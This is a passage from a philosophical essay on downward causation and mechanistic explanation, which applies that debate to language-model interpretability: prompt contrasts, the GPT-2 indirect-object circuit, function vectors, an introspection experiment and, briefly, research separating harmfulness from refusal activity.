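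Blanchard considers a different remedy, which requires causes to be proportional to their effects, meaning just specific enough to account for them. The verdict fails this requirement because changing another judge's vote can change the verdict without affecting the first judge. But Woodward does not treat proportionality as necessary for causation, and Blanchard argues that requiring it would rule out too much. For example, people sometimes survive being shot at close range, so firing a gun might not be specific enough to count as a cause of death.

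Thomas Polger and colleagues make a third proposal, which is to evaluate interventions relative to a chosen set of variables that must satisfy independent fixability. The gun's firing and the victim's death can form such a set if we leave out the particles. Blanchard replies with a dilemma. If the set has to include everything on which both variables depend, it must include the particles, and firing the gun no longer counts as a cause of the death. If the set may omit such things, we can also omit the first judge's vote, and the verdict is again wrongly counted as having an effect.

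The choice of variables also affects whether independent fixability detects a part. Suppose the court convicted by majority. Every combination of the verdict and the first judge's vote would then be possible, so the two would pass the test, even though her vote would still help make up the verdict. Adding a second judge's vote makes the set fail, because the court cannot acquit if both judges vote to convict. Similarly, a worm may be able to back away with ALML silent, but not with every neuron and muscle silent. Testing a behaviour against one component at a time can therefore make the component look like a separate event.

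Even without these difficulties, an intervention that changes a whole and its parts together cannot by itself show which of them caused the effect. Fazzini argues in *Fat-handed Interventions, Downward Causation and the Limits of Interventionism* that if changing a mental state always changes the brain too, the results are equally compatible with the view that the mental state has no effects. He concludes that interventionists need assumptions about causation that their experiments do not provide. Woodward can answer that citing the higher-level variable loses nothing when the lower-level detail is irrelevant. This justifies using that variable in an explanation, but it does not show that the variable has a causal power its realisers lack.

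### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes the stronger claim that higher-level variables can carry more causal information than the detailed variables beneath them. He calls this causal emergence and measures it using effective information. To calculate effective information, one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how much information the next state gives about the chosen state.

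In one of his examples, a system has four detailed states and changes at each step with these probabilities:

| State now | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Next state 3 | Next state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Once we know which state the experimenter set, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in three quarters of cases and zero in the rest, which averages 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

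We can group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter sets each half the time, the next state is enough to identify which one was set, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information because it drops differences that have no effect. Within A, the detailed state is irrelevant to what happens next, so Woodward's conditional irrelevance holds exactly.

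The higher score also depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. Setting A and B equally often means choosing state 4 half the time instead of a quarter. If the detailed states are set with those same frequencies, with states 1, 2 and 3 each chosen one sixth of the time, the detailed description also scores 1 bit. The next state then has about 1.79 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.79 remain once the chosen state is known. So the coarse description can match the detailed one with fewer states, but it is less clear that the higher level has additional causal power.

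Craver and Bechtel already accept that there are higher-level causes. Hoel's measure might help to identify them, but in this example it relates one state of a system to a later state of the same system. States 1 to 4 are detailed states of the whole system, not of its parts, and A is a less detailed description of three of them. Being in A now affects which detailed state comes next, since the next state cannot be state 4. But here an earlier state affects a later one, which is compatible with the ban on a process causing events inside itself.

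## Emergence and constraint as forms of downward causation

In Woodward's examples and in Hoel's, a less detailed variable affects something later. Some philosophers and scientists mean more than this by downward causation. They hold that a whole governs the very parts that make it up, which can mean at least three things:

- Strong emergence: the whole has powers that its parts, however organised, do not explain.
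- Role-shaping: the whole determines which powers its parts exercise, but does not cause them to exercise those powers.
- Constraint: the way a system is organised limits what its parts can do.

To tell whether any of these involves a whole causing changes in its own parts, we can ask whether the supposed influence is distinct from the part, whether it comes earlier, and whether Craver and Bechtel's combination of causation and constitution already covers the case.

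### Sperry's wheel

The neuroscientist Roger Sperry argued in 1969 that the conscious mind directs nerve cells much as a wheel rolling downhill carries its atoms along. Each atom's path depends on the wheel's size and shape, regardless of what the atom would have done alone.

The dependence is real. Suppose a rigid wheel of radius r rolls straight down a slope without slipping. When it has turned through an angle θ, an atom that started on the rim at the point of contact has reached

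x = r(θ − sin θ), y = r(1 − cos θ),

where x is the distance along the slope and y the height above it. The atom moves in a series of arches. It comes to rest for an instant whenever it touches the slope, and at the top of each arch it moves twice as fast as the hub. The single number θ fixes the position of every atom in the wheel.

But the wheel's rolling consists of its atoms' motions, so it is not distinct from the motion of any one atom. Gravity and the forces from neighbouring atoms move the atom, and none of these contains it. Craver and Bechtel's translation therefore covers the case. Gravity and the slope act on the wheel's atoms, the atoms act on one another, and their motions together make up the rolling. Krickel could add that an earlier stage of the rolling caused the atom's later position.

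The wheel's atoms and the bonds between them also fully explain its rolling. Strong emergence requires a whole whose behaviour cannot be fully explained this way.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim's best-known argument is directed at wholes of that kind. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, set out the two conditions he placed on an emergent property M. It must supervene on some basic conditions P, so that systems alike in P are alike in M. It must also resist functional reduction. Being poisonous does not resist it, because it amounts to having some chemical property that does harm, and chemists can find out which. Suppose that M is a conscious decision, P is the state of the brain from which it emerges, and X is the movement of an arm. Spelled out in full, the argument runs:

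1. Given the laws of nature, P is sufficient for M.
2. M is sufficient for X, as the emergentist claims.
3. So P is sufficient for X.
4. Any physical event that has a cause at a given time has a physical cause at that time.
5. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes at once, except in unusual cases, as when two bullets reach a heart together.
6. The arm's movement is not one of those cases.
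7. M is not identical with P.

Kim concludes that P causes the movement and that M does nothing. His argument applies to any irreducible higher-level cause, whether its effect is at a higher, lower or the same level, so it is not specifically about wholes acting on their own parts.

Mossio and colleagues think the argument does not need step 4, the causal closure of the physical. In their view, it needs only the weaker principle that higher levels arise from lower ones and do not violate their laws. The argument needs some premise of this kind because a condition can be sufficient for an event without causing it, as with the reading on a perfectly reliable barometer.

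One emergentist reply is that the argument proves too much. If the brain's state makes the decision causally redundant, then the state of the brain's molecules should make the brain's state redundant, and so on down. If there is no lowest level, nothing causes anything. Kim answered that physics does have a lowest level, the fundamental particles, and that he had meant to question only mental causes. Mossio and colleagues doubt that a lowest level exists. Even if they are right, this reply shows that the argument fails without identifying the false step. Woodward's defence of higher-level causes, by contrast, amounts to rejecting step 5, since he does not treat a cause and its lower-level details as competing.

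A strong emergentist can reject step 4 and hold that organised wholes cause physical events that the physics of their parts does not account for. The philosopher C. D. Broad thought in 1925 that chemistry might provide an example, because nobody could work out the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. Two years later Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the bond in a hydrogen molecule, and chemistry soon stopped being a good example. The position is still coherent. It would gain support if the molecules in a living cell departed from what physics predicts for molecules in that arrangement, but no such departure is known.

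Mossio and colleagues argue that philosophers have confused irreducibility to a whole's parts in their actual arrangement with irreducibility to the parts taken separately. A property of the whole can be reducible to the arranged parts, and have exactly the same causal powers as they do, yet be irreducible to the separate parts. They also distinguish irreducibility from unpredictability. On their account, an emergent property can be new even if someone could have derived it in advance.

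This escapes the argument, but only by denying step 7. If M has the same powers as the organised parts, Kim has nothing left to exclude and could accept the result. The position is close to that of Fazekas and Kertész, who identify a whole with its organised parts. It allows organisation to have effects in biology without giving the whole any power that the organised parts lack.

Craver and Bechtel take no position on whether strongly emergent properties are possible. They point out that such a property would have no mechanistic explanation, and so would not be at a higher mechanistic level than anything. If a strongly emergent decision changed a neuron, the neuron's activity would not be a component of the decision. The decision would be an unusual cause, but it would affect a distinct property in the ordinary way and could precede its effect. Craver and Bechtel's translation would not apply,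 because it requires a constitutive relation. Strong emergence would therefore make the puzzle about wholes and parts easier, because that puzzle arises only when the parts make up the whole.

They add that some writers use "strong emergence" for properties that nobody could predict from the parts in isolation or in simpler arrangements. Such properties can still have mechanistic explanations, and their mechanisms have levels in the usual way.

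### Wholes that shape the roles of their parts

In *Reduction and Emergence in Science and Philosophy* (2016), Carl Gillett tries to reconcile composition with downward influence. He accepts that a whole consists entirely of its parts and adds no energy or force of its own. But he argues that parts may have some powers only when they belong to certain wholes, and that the whole determines that they have them. He calls this relation machresis and describes it as shaping the roles of the parts. Gillett does not count it as causation because it holds at a single time and transfers nothing. It also differs from constitution because it runs from the whole to its parts.

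Among other scientists, Gillett draws on Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in rabbits' olfactory bulbs, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. When a rabbit inhaled a familiar smell, neurons across the whole bulb joined in a shared oscillation that was stronger in some places than in others. Freeman thought the individual neurons had lost some independence to the population. Gillett interprets this to mean that the neurons make up the population, which also determines how they contribute.

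Machresis fails two of the tests for causation, as Gillett intends, because the population is not distinct from its neurons and machresis does not act earlier than its effect. It still challenges Craver and Bechtel, whose translation contains only causal and constitutive relations. If machresis exists, their translation leaves something out.

It is hard to show that parts gain new powers inside a whole, because they often behave differently there for ordinary reasons. Bechtel (2017), in *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, describes the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's master clock, which has about 10,000 neurons on each side. When researchers separated these neurons, each kept up a daily rhythm, but the length of the cycle varied widely from neuron to neuron. In intact tissue their rhythms are synchronized, because the cells release molecules, including a hormone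 called VIP, that bind to receptors on other cells and adjust their clocks. Each neuron changes its rhythm because it receives different signals, so we need not suppose that it has gained a new power.

To support machresis, an experimenter would have to show that a neuron in the population responds differently to the same local conditions. Let R be its response, L its own internal state together with every signal and field that reaches it, and W the state of the population. If

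P(R | L, W) = P(R | L)

for every state of the population, the local conditions account for everything the neuron does. Physiologists can come close to this test with a technique that feeds an isolated neuron the electrical input it would have received in tissue. Gillett agrees that the question is empirical. Freeman's recordings do not settle it, because they show neurons oscillating together but not whether their local inputs account for this.

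### Constraints and the time they last

Constraints are much easier to find. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) develops a definition that its authors share with Alvaro Moreno. A constraint affects a process but is not changed by it over the period that matters for that process. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction and is unchanged at the end. Blood vessels channel the flow of oxygen, and the passing blood does not alter them within a few heartbeats.

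A definition of constraint has to specify a time period because nothing in a body stays unchanged for long. Enzymes break down and vessels wear out, and other processes replace or repair them. A blood vessel constrains blood flow over a few seconds, but over some months it is a product of growth and repair.

An enzyme is distinct from the molecules whose reaction it speeds up, and it exists before they react. Removing it slows the reaction, so on Woodward's theory it is a cause. It is an ordinary cause, but it would be easy to overlook in Craver and Bechtel's translation, which traces a chain of changes from one component to the next, because an enzyme that doesn't change is not a link in that chain. Like the bicycle's bracket, it is a standing condition. An explanation of why Hal's cells use more glucose should mention both the rise in ADP and the enzymes that were already there, and Craver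 and Bechtel's view allows this.

Montévil and Mossio argue that living things are distinguished by closure, in which constraints depend on one another for their continued existence. *Closure, causal* (Mossio 2013) adds that these constraints together help determine the conditions under which the whole organisation can exist. This closure is unrelated to the causal closure in Kim's argument.

A cell's membrane is a convenient example. It stops enzymes and raw materials from drifting away. Some of those enzymes make lipids, the fatty molecules of which the membrane consists, and the new lipids replace the ones that the membrane loses:

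membrane holds enzymes in → enzymes make lipids → lipids renew the membrane → membrane holds enzymes in

The membrane constrains the movement of molecules, and the enzymes constrain the making of lipids. Without either, the other would eventually disappear. Each arrow in the diagram links two things, neither of which contains the other, and each takes time. The lipids made in one hour repair the membrane that will hold the enzymes in during the next. So the case doesn't involve the kind of circle Kim objected to, even though it can look like a whole that produces its own parts, which is roughly how Kant described organisms. The translation therefore covers it, because the membrane and the enzymes affect each other by turns, and their activities make up the cell's maintenance of itself.

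Mossio and colleagues agree that closure does not require a whole to act on its own parts. They distinguish that idea from the harmless one that things at one level of description affect separate things at another. They leave open that a whole might act on its parts if nobody could derive its properties from theirs. It is hard to see how this would help, because being unable to derive a cell's properties from those of its parts is a limit on what people can work out and does not make the cell distinct from its membrane.

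### When a whole constrains its components

Closure is one way to draw the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Bechtel looks for a similar way to draw the boundaries of mechanisms. He concedes that he and Craver never said what it takes for a group of parts to make up a higher-level whole.

Bechtel's example is the daily clock inside the cells of mammals. Two genes, Per and Cry, code for the proteins PER and CRY. The proteins join up, enter the cell's nucleus and block the molecules that switch the genes on. Production stops until enough of the protein has broken down, then resumes. Researchers who reduced the activity of other genes found more than 300 that also alter the clock's timing or strength. They still treated these genes as outside influences on the clock, and Bechtel wants a principled reason for doing so.

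He finds it in the mathematics of networks. If components are points and their effects on one another are lines, a mechanism should appear as a module, a group of points with many more links to each other than to points elsewhere. One measure of this is the clustering coefficient. For a component with k neighbours,

C = (links among the neighbours) ÷ (k(k − 1)/2).

If a component has four neighbours, six links are possible between those neighbours, so C is 5/6 if five of the links exist. The 300 additional genes have far fewer connections to the core of the clock than the core's own members do.

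Clustering matters to Bechtel because densely linked components often form feedback loops, and feedback changes a module's state over time, so the module responds differently to the same input. For example, a pulse of light delays an animal's clock early in the night, advances it late in the night, and has no effect during the day. This is because light increases the activity of the Per gene. During the day, the gene is already as active as it can be. Early in the night, its activity is falling, so light extends the clock's current day. Near dawn, its activity is rising, so light makes the clock's next day start sooner.

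Bechtel regards this dependence on the state of the module as the mark of top-down causation. But he also observes that the phase of the clock is identical to the concentrations of PER, CRY and related proteins. The phase therefore does not cause those concentrations. The protein that has already accumulated affects the gene's response to light, and it is distinct from that response and precedes it. Bechtel likewise says that feedback in general changes what a part does next, not what it is doing now. The same translation applies here. Light and the accumulated protein both affect the gene, and these activities are part of the clock's resetting.

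The network criterion is helpful but does not quite pick out the wholes that Bechtel wants. Four components that each act on the next in a ring can oscillate, yet each has a clustering coefficient of 0 because its neighbours are not linked to each other. Three components can have the highest possible clustering without feedback, if A acts on B and C, and B acts on C. Feedback explains the different responses to light, so it should count for more than clustering in deciding where a mechanism ends.

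Bechtel adds that the whole also constrains its parts at each moment, simply because they are situated in it. The idea comes from mechanics, and Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, develop it. Two particles that can move freely in space have six coordinates between them. If a rigid bond of length d joins them, then

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)² = d²,

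and only five of the coordinates can vary independently. Larger objects add further constraints. A large molecule can move in fewer ways once it belongs to a cell membrane, and the membrane can move in fewer ways once the cell belongs to an animal. Winning and Bechtel argue that constraints give mechanisms their causal powers, since particles without any would only move about in disorder.

Because the equation holds at every instant, it idealises the constraint as acting without delay. Real bonds consist of forces, and a push on one side of a steel wheel travels to the other at the speed of sound in steel, which takes about a ten-thousandth of a second for a wheel 60 centimetres across. Physicists can ignore this delay and replace an enormous number of interactions between neighbouring atoms with one equation, but each effect still comes after its cause. The atoms are arranged as a wheel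 at any single moment, but that is a fact about composition.

Bechtel also uses constraints to answer Kim. We cannot calculate where a marble will roll from the laws of motion alone, because we also have to find out that it is on a sloping surface and include the slope in the calculation. He infers that the physical world is open-ended, not closed. But causal closure requires that physical events have physical causes, not that we can deduce those events from laws alone. The slope is a physical object and its effect on the marble is physical, so Kim can accept everything Bechtel says about it.

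Winning and Bechtel apply the idea beyond wholes and parts, because one mechanism can also control another. Bechtel and Bich, in *Organisms Need Mechanisms; Mechanisms Need Organisms*, describe mechanisms as sets of constraints on the flow of free energy, some of them flexible enough for other mechanisms to alter. When the controlling mechanism is separate from the one it controls, cause and effect are distinct, as required, and the causation is ordinary.

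A harder case for Craver and Bechtel comes from the retina. Starburst amacrine cells have branches, called dendrites, that spread out from the cell body in all directions. Each dendrite responds to light moving outwards from the cell body. Anderson, in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, explains that this depends partly on neighbouring cells. Light moving inwards reaches a neighbour first, and the neighbour inhibits the dendrite. Inhibition builds up slowly and lasts, so it outweighs the excitation when it arrives first. When the light moves outwards, successive excitatory signals reinforce one another and the inhibition arrives too late.

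Anderson concludes that the mechanism for what the dendrite does includes things that are neither inside the dendrite nor at a lower level. He proposes replacing constitution with the broader notion of an enabling constraint. The neighbours' influence on the dendrite is ordinary causation, since they are distinct from it and their inhibition has to arrive early to have its effect. The constitutive account does need revision, either by treating the neighbours as outside causes of the dendrite's response or by assigning the phenomenon to a larger system that includes the dendrite. The second option fits how physiologists describe the retina and preserves constitution, but the dendrite is then no longer the thing that ψs.

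### Top-down causation in the brain

Potter and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Beyond Mechanism* that switching on particular neurons can make an animal eat or flee only because the rest of the nervous system is set up to respond to them. They appeal to such constraints because, in their view, neuroscientists who trigger a behaviour by activating neurons with light too often conclude that those neurons drive it.

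Potter and Mitchell begin with single cells. How a neuron responds to the signals it receives depends on the strengths of its connections and its current voltage, which the neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse calls its criteria for firing. Changing these criteria can change the neuron's response to the same signals. Potter and Mitchell connect this with Fred Dretske's distinction between a triggering cause, such as turning a car's ignition key, and a structuring cause, such as wiring the car so that the key starts the engine. Learning and evolution are structuring causes of behaviour, and Donald Campbell's argument that natural selection is a downward cause starts from the same idea.

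Criteria and structuring causes both pass the tests for causation. A neuron's connections exist before it fires on a given occasion, and the learning that shaped them came earlier still. Including these causes in an explanation corrects the habit of citing only the latest signal, without positing a whole that acts on its own parts.

Potter and Mitchell also claim that there is whole-part causation in populations of neurons, citing as one example the electric field that many neurons generate together. There is good evidence that such fields affect how readily individual neurons fire. The total field includes a contribution from the neuron it affects, but subtracting that contribution leaves the field produced by the other neurons. Another example is an attractor, a pattern of activity into which a population tends to settle. The preceding activity and the connections between the neurons cause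 what each neuron does at a given moment. The pattern at that moment does not, because it includes what the neuron is doing.

Their answer to Kim is that signalling between neurons is partly random, so the detailed state of a brain does not fully determine what happens next. This leaves what they call causal slack, which means the brain's organisation can help determine the outcome. However, the detailed state includes every connection, so it already fixes that organisation. The organisation adds nothing to the detailed state unless it changes the probabilities that state sets for later events. Such a change would be strong emergence, which needs evidence of its own. Random events do not supply that evidence, since physics can assign them probabilities.

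Potter and Mitchell argue more convincingly from the observation that neurons often respond to broad patterns rather than to details. A cell may respond to how many signals arrive within a short period, whatever their exact timing. Many detailed states then have the same effect, and the pattern is the right cause to cite, for the reason Woodward gives.

They distinguish two meanings of top-down causation in the brain. In the first, signals travel from regions concerned with goals to regions concerned with particular actions. Neither region contains the other, so this is causation between parts, and "top" refers to a position in a control hierarchy. In the second, which they admit is more controversial, mental states affect neural states in a way that depends on what the mental states mean. They hold that a thought is a pattern of neural activity whose meaning depends on connections shaped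 by past experience.

On this account, a thought can affect other neurons because they are sensitive to its pattern. Those neurons are downstream of the pattern and not part of it, so the thought is a higher-level cause but does not cause changes in its own components. If a thought extends over the whole brain, those neurons are part of it, and only an earlier stage of the thought can affect what they do later.

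## Whether a prompt contrast changes a behaviour or only its input

In a prompt contrast, researchers run a language model on two prompts, or two sets of prompts, that differ in one chosen respect, and look for parts whose activity differs. Changing the prompt may change only the model's input, and an attention head may respond to that change without contributing to the behaviour being studied, such as working out who received a gift. A difference in the head's activity is therefore not enough to show that the behaviour activated it, though it is natural to report the result that way.

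### A network with three parts

A very small network is enough to show the difficulty. It has an input x, which is either 0 or 1, three internal parts and an output y:

A = x, B = x, C = 1, y = A · C.

The table shows two normal runs, followed by runs in which an experimenter forces one part to take a value.

| Run | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
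| x = 1, A forced to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x = 1, B forced to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1, C forced to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0, B forced to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Changing x from 0 to 1 changes A and B, so a contrast picks out both. But B has no effect on the output, whatever value the experimenter gives it. In his 2007 book, Craver called such a part a sterile effect. The contrast also misses C, which does not change, although the output disappears without it. C is a standing condition, like the bicycle's bottom bracket.

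Each part's share of the change in y is the change in that part multiplied by y's sensitivity to it. Using the sensitivities at x = 1, A's share is 1 × 1 = 1, B's is 1 × 0 = 0 and C's is 0 × 1 = 0. These shares correctly attribute the whole difference between the two outputs to A, but they don't identify everything y needs in order to be 1. It also needs C, whose share is 0 only because C doesn't change.

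CR2*, the top-down condition in Craver and colleagues' test, doesn't distinguish the three parts either. It requires only that a part be active when the input brings about the output, and all three equal 1 when x is 1. Only A also meets both bottom-up conditions.

A prompt contrast in a real language model gives strong evidence that the difference between the prompts caused the differences in internal activity, because the experimenter sets the whole prompt, the weights stay fixed and nothing else differs between the runs. If the prompts differ in several ways, the contrast does not show which of those differences mattered. It also does not show that the changed activity contributed to the model's behaviour, or that the parts whose activity stayed the same played no role.

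### Finding the indirect object

One of the most closely studied prompt contrasts comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which examined how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, generated from 15 templates, the model scored the right name higher than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time.

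For the contrast, Wang and colleagues kept the templates, and so the grammar, but put in three unrelated names. Somebody other than Mary or John now gives the drink, so no name occurs twice and no single name is the obvious answer. They then ran the model on a two-name prompt, but replaced one head's output along a chosen route with its output from the matching three-name prompt. If this narrowed the gap between the two names' scores, the head had been helping. A part like B would fail this bottom-up step.

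Working backwards from the output, they first found three heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence. These name movers attend mostly to the recipient's name. Four other heads attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name. Those four in turn rely on heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. The signal passed between these groups is partly the repeated name itself, but mostly the position where it first appeared.

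Other heads were harder to interpret. Two lower the score of the right name, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the gap between the scores fell by only 5 per cent, because further heads took over the copying. A contrast can show what these backup heads do in a normal run, but not what they would do if other heads were knocked out.

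The team knocked out a head by replacing its activity with an average over other prompts. They point out that this removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that the head is producing a name at all. Likewise, in the small network, C's average over the two inputs is 1, so replacing C with its average changes nothing, while setting it to 0 eliminates the output.

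This is also why they averaged over three-name prompts. Every two-name prompt repeats a name, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. That information is constant among two-name prompts, like C, but varies between two-name and three-name prompts, like A. So whether a part's contribution shows up depends on which prompts the researcher compares, even though the model is the same.

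Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that, on their own, reproduced 87 per cent of the average gap between the two names' scores. But the set failed their hardest test, in which they searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the set and the whole model differently. For some groups, the results differed by almost as much as the original gap.

### What later work changed

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against describing the task as a single behaviour. It traced the heads that mattered on each prompt separately. In GPT-2 small, the results fell into two clusters according to whether the recipient's name came before or after the giver's. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers, copies the name in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. When the recipient comes second,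 four heads mark that name as the second item in a pair. When the recipient comes first, this can't work, and the name mover receives more general cues about parallel structure. A language model produced these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive, but the clusters do not depend on them. A contrast that averages over both name orders would show only that the head responds.

Small changes to the task also matter. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants with, for instance, three people instead of two, or letters in place of names. They looked for the important connections for each variant, then tested whether those connections also accounted for the model's behaviour on another variant. In GPT-2 small, this worked in only one direction for six of the seven pairs they compared, and in neither direction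 for the seventh. They also mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, and the usual method returned a single set of connections that did well on both. Good performance therefore doesn't show that the prompts share a mechanism.

Even on the same task, models can produce the same behaviour with different parts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random training seed. All six chose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time. The team replaced the activity of sets of heads with their activity on a different prompt, and looked for the smallest set that produced that prompt's answer at least nine times in ten. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the others needed two.

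The original 26 heads also fail to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages and compared answers prompt by prompt. The 26 heads matched the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right but only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. Adding back 63 head-position pairs raised the match on errors from 14 to 75 per cent in a fresh set of prompts, and barely affected the match on correct answers.

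The rarity of errors only partly explains why the search missed these heads. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the weight in an automated search, the match on errors rose from 9 to 37 per cent, but the match on correct answers fell somewhat. So a set of heads can account for the average difference between two kinds of prompt and still leave out much of what determines the model's answer to a particular prompt.

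### What a change of prompt can alter

A contrast might alter any of the following:

- **The input.** The model receives a different text.
- **Whether the behaviour occurs.** The model picks out the recipient on one prompt and not on the other.
- **The mapping from inputs to outputs.** The model would respond differently to the same text.

Every prompt contrast changes the input. The contrast between two-name and three-name prompts also changes whether the behaviour occurs, because a three-name prompt has no recipient for the model to pick out. Since both change together, a head that responds to the contrast may be detecting the repeated name, regardless of what the model answers.

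A researcher can make a closer comparison by taking prompts from one template and comparing those the model gets right with those it gets wrong. How many count as wrong depends on the scoring. Wang and colleagues checked only which of the two names scored higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which describes the right name as the expected next token, reports that GPT-2 small succeeds 79.7 per cent of the time. If the right name is "Mary" and the model ranks it above "John" but below "the", the answer counts as correct only under the first standard.

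Even these comparisons vary the input. A worm may back away from one tap and ignore an identical one a minute later, but a model with fixed weights computes the same scores whenever it gets the same text, apart from rounding errors, even if sampling then picks different tokens. The prompt therefore determines whether the model scores "Mary" above "John". A researcher can change which name scores higher by changing the prompt, something inside the model or the weights, but none of these acts on the behaviour alone. The old problem of intervening on a whole therefore arises even in a system that the experimenter fully controls.

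That leaves the mapping, which Baumgartner and Casini take to be the phenomenon itself. In a worm, only something like rewiring the brain would change it. If they are right, no prompt can change a language model's behaviour in the relevant sense, because prompts don't change the weights. But this conclusion holds only for one way of delimiting the behaviour.

### Instructions that change the mapping

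Suppose a prompt has two parts, a prefix that contains an instruction or some examples, and a query. Then

y = f(prefix, query),

where the weights determine f. If we hold the prefix fixed, what remains is a mapping from queries to answers. With two prefixes and two queries, a model might answer as follows:

| Prefix | Query "hot" | Query "small" |
|---|---|---|
| Give the opposite | cold | large |
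| Translate into French | chaud | petit |

If the phenomenon is the model's response to a whole text, moving from one row to the other changes only the input. If it is how the model answers queries in the present conversation, the same move replaces one mapping from queries to answers with another. This changes the phenomenon in the sense Baumgartner and Casini required, without any rewiring. Neither definition is wrong. An engineer who wants to know what the weights can do will prefer the first, and someone who wants to know how the model gives opposites will prefer the second.

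To show that changing the prefix changes a rule, an experimenter has to test several queries under each prefix. With "hot" as the only query, the change from "cold" to "chaud" shows only that one answer changed.

The small network can represent this if C depends on the prefix instead of always being 1. Let C be 1 after one prefix and −1 after another, so that y = x after the first and y = −x after the second. Contrasting two queries after the same prefix still flags A and B but misses C, because C sets the mapping and the mapping hasn't changed. Contrasting the two prefixes changes the mapping and flags only C.

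Something similar happens in real models. In 2023 Eric Todd and colleagues gave language models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged the outputs of a few attention heads at the end of the lists. When they added this average, which they called a function vector, to a run in which the model saw a new word and no examples, the model often gave the word's opposite. Roee Hendel and colleagues obtained a similar result the same year by copying an activation, which they called a task vector, from a run with examples into a run without them. In both cases, activity produced by the examples was enough, on many tasks, to make a model treat a new query as if it had seen the examples.

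These results suggest how the mapping changes. Since attention heads never draw on later tokens, the activity at the prefix's positions cannot depend on the query. Writing that activity as h(prefix), we get

y = k(h(prefix), query),

where k covers the rest of the computation. The prefix sets h, and h determines how the model will treat whatever query follows.

On the narrower delimitation, the experimenter has changed the phenomenon and not merely its input, but this does not seem to give a defender of downward causation what they need. The mapping is different because h is different, and h is activity in parts. The heads' carrying the function vector therefore explains the new mapping, not the other way round. Once h is in place, it affects how other heads respond to the query, and one could describe it as a state of the model, a readiness to give opposites. But that state does not contain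 the later responses and comes before them in the computation. Krickel accepts this sort of cause when she lets an early stage of a mouse's swim affect its hippocampus later, and Craver and Bechtel can accept it too, though they would call it something else.

### Copying one sentence while thinking of something else

In most prompt experiments, the output changes along with the input, so it is hard to tell which of the two a part's activity correlates with. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that held the visible output fixed in Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt told the model to write a given sentence and nothing else, and either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing or not to think about it.

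To measure the result, the researchers needed a vector for each word. They obtained it by recording the model's activity on a prompt about the word and subtracting the average over many other prompts. They then computed the cosine similarity between this vector v and the model's activity a on each token of the copied sentence:

cos(a, v) = a · v / (|a| |v|).

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For comparison, the researchers did the same with vectors for unrelated words.

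On average, every model tested had a higher similarity when told to think about the word than when told not to. In most models, the similarity was above the baseline even when they were told not to think about it. The gap usually appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the similarity returned to the baseline by the last layer, but in older models it did not.

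Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so its presence doesn't explain the gap. A nearby "don't" doesn't explain it either, because the gap was much smaller or absent when the prompt only remarked that the user often thinks about aquariums, or doesn't. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the direct instruction.

What the experiment shows about parts and wholes again depends on the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is copying the sentence, the model does the same thing in both conditions, but the activity differs. The extra activity looks like B in the small network, at least in the newer models, where it fades before reaching the output. Only removing that activity could confirm that the model can copy the sentence without it.

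If the phenomenon is thinking about aquariums, the contrast does seem to switch the behaviour on and off. But the recorded activity is then the only evidence that the behaviour occurred, because the model writes the same sentence either way. Craver and colleagues define a phenomenon by an input and an output, and this one has no separate output. A researcher could not silence the activity and check whether the thinking had stopped. The experiment therefore separates internal activity from output very well, but it leaves no independent whole whose effect on the parts one could test.

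### Harmful requests and refused requests

A feature of the input and a behaviour can also coincide by accident. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers looking for the activity behind refusal usually compared harmful requests that a model refused with harmless ones that it accepted. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the activity found this way might reflect either the harmfulness of the request or the decision to refuse it, because the comparison changes both.

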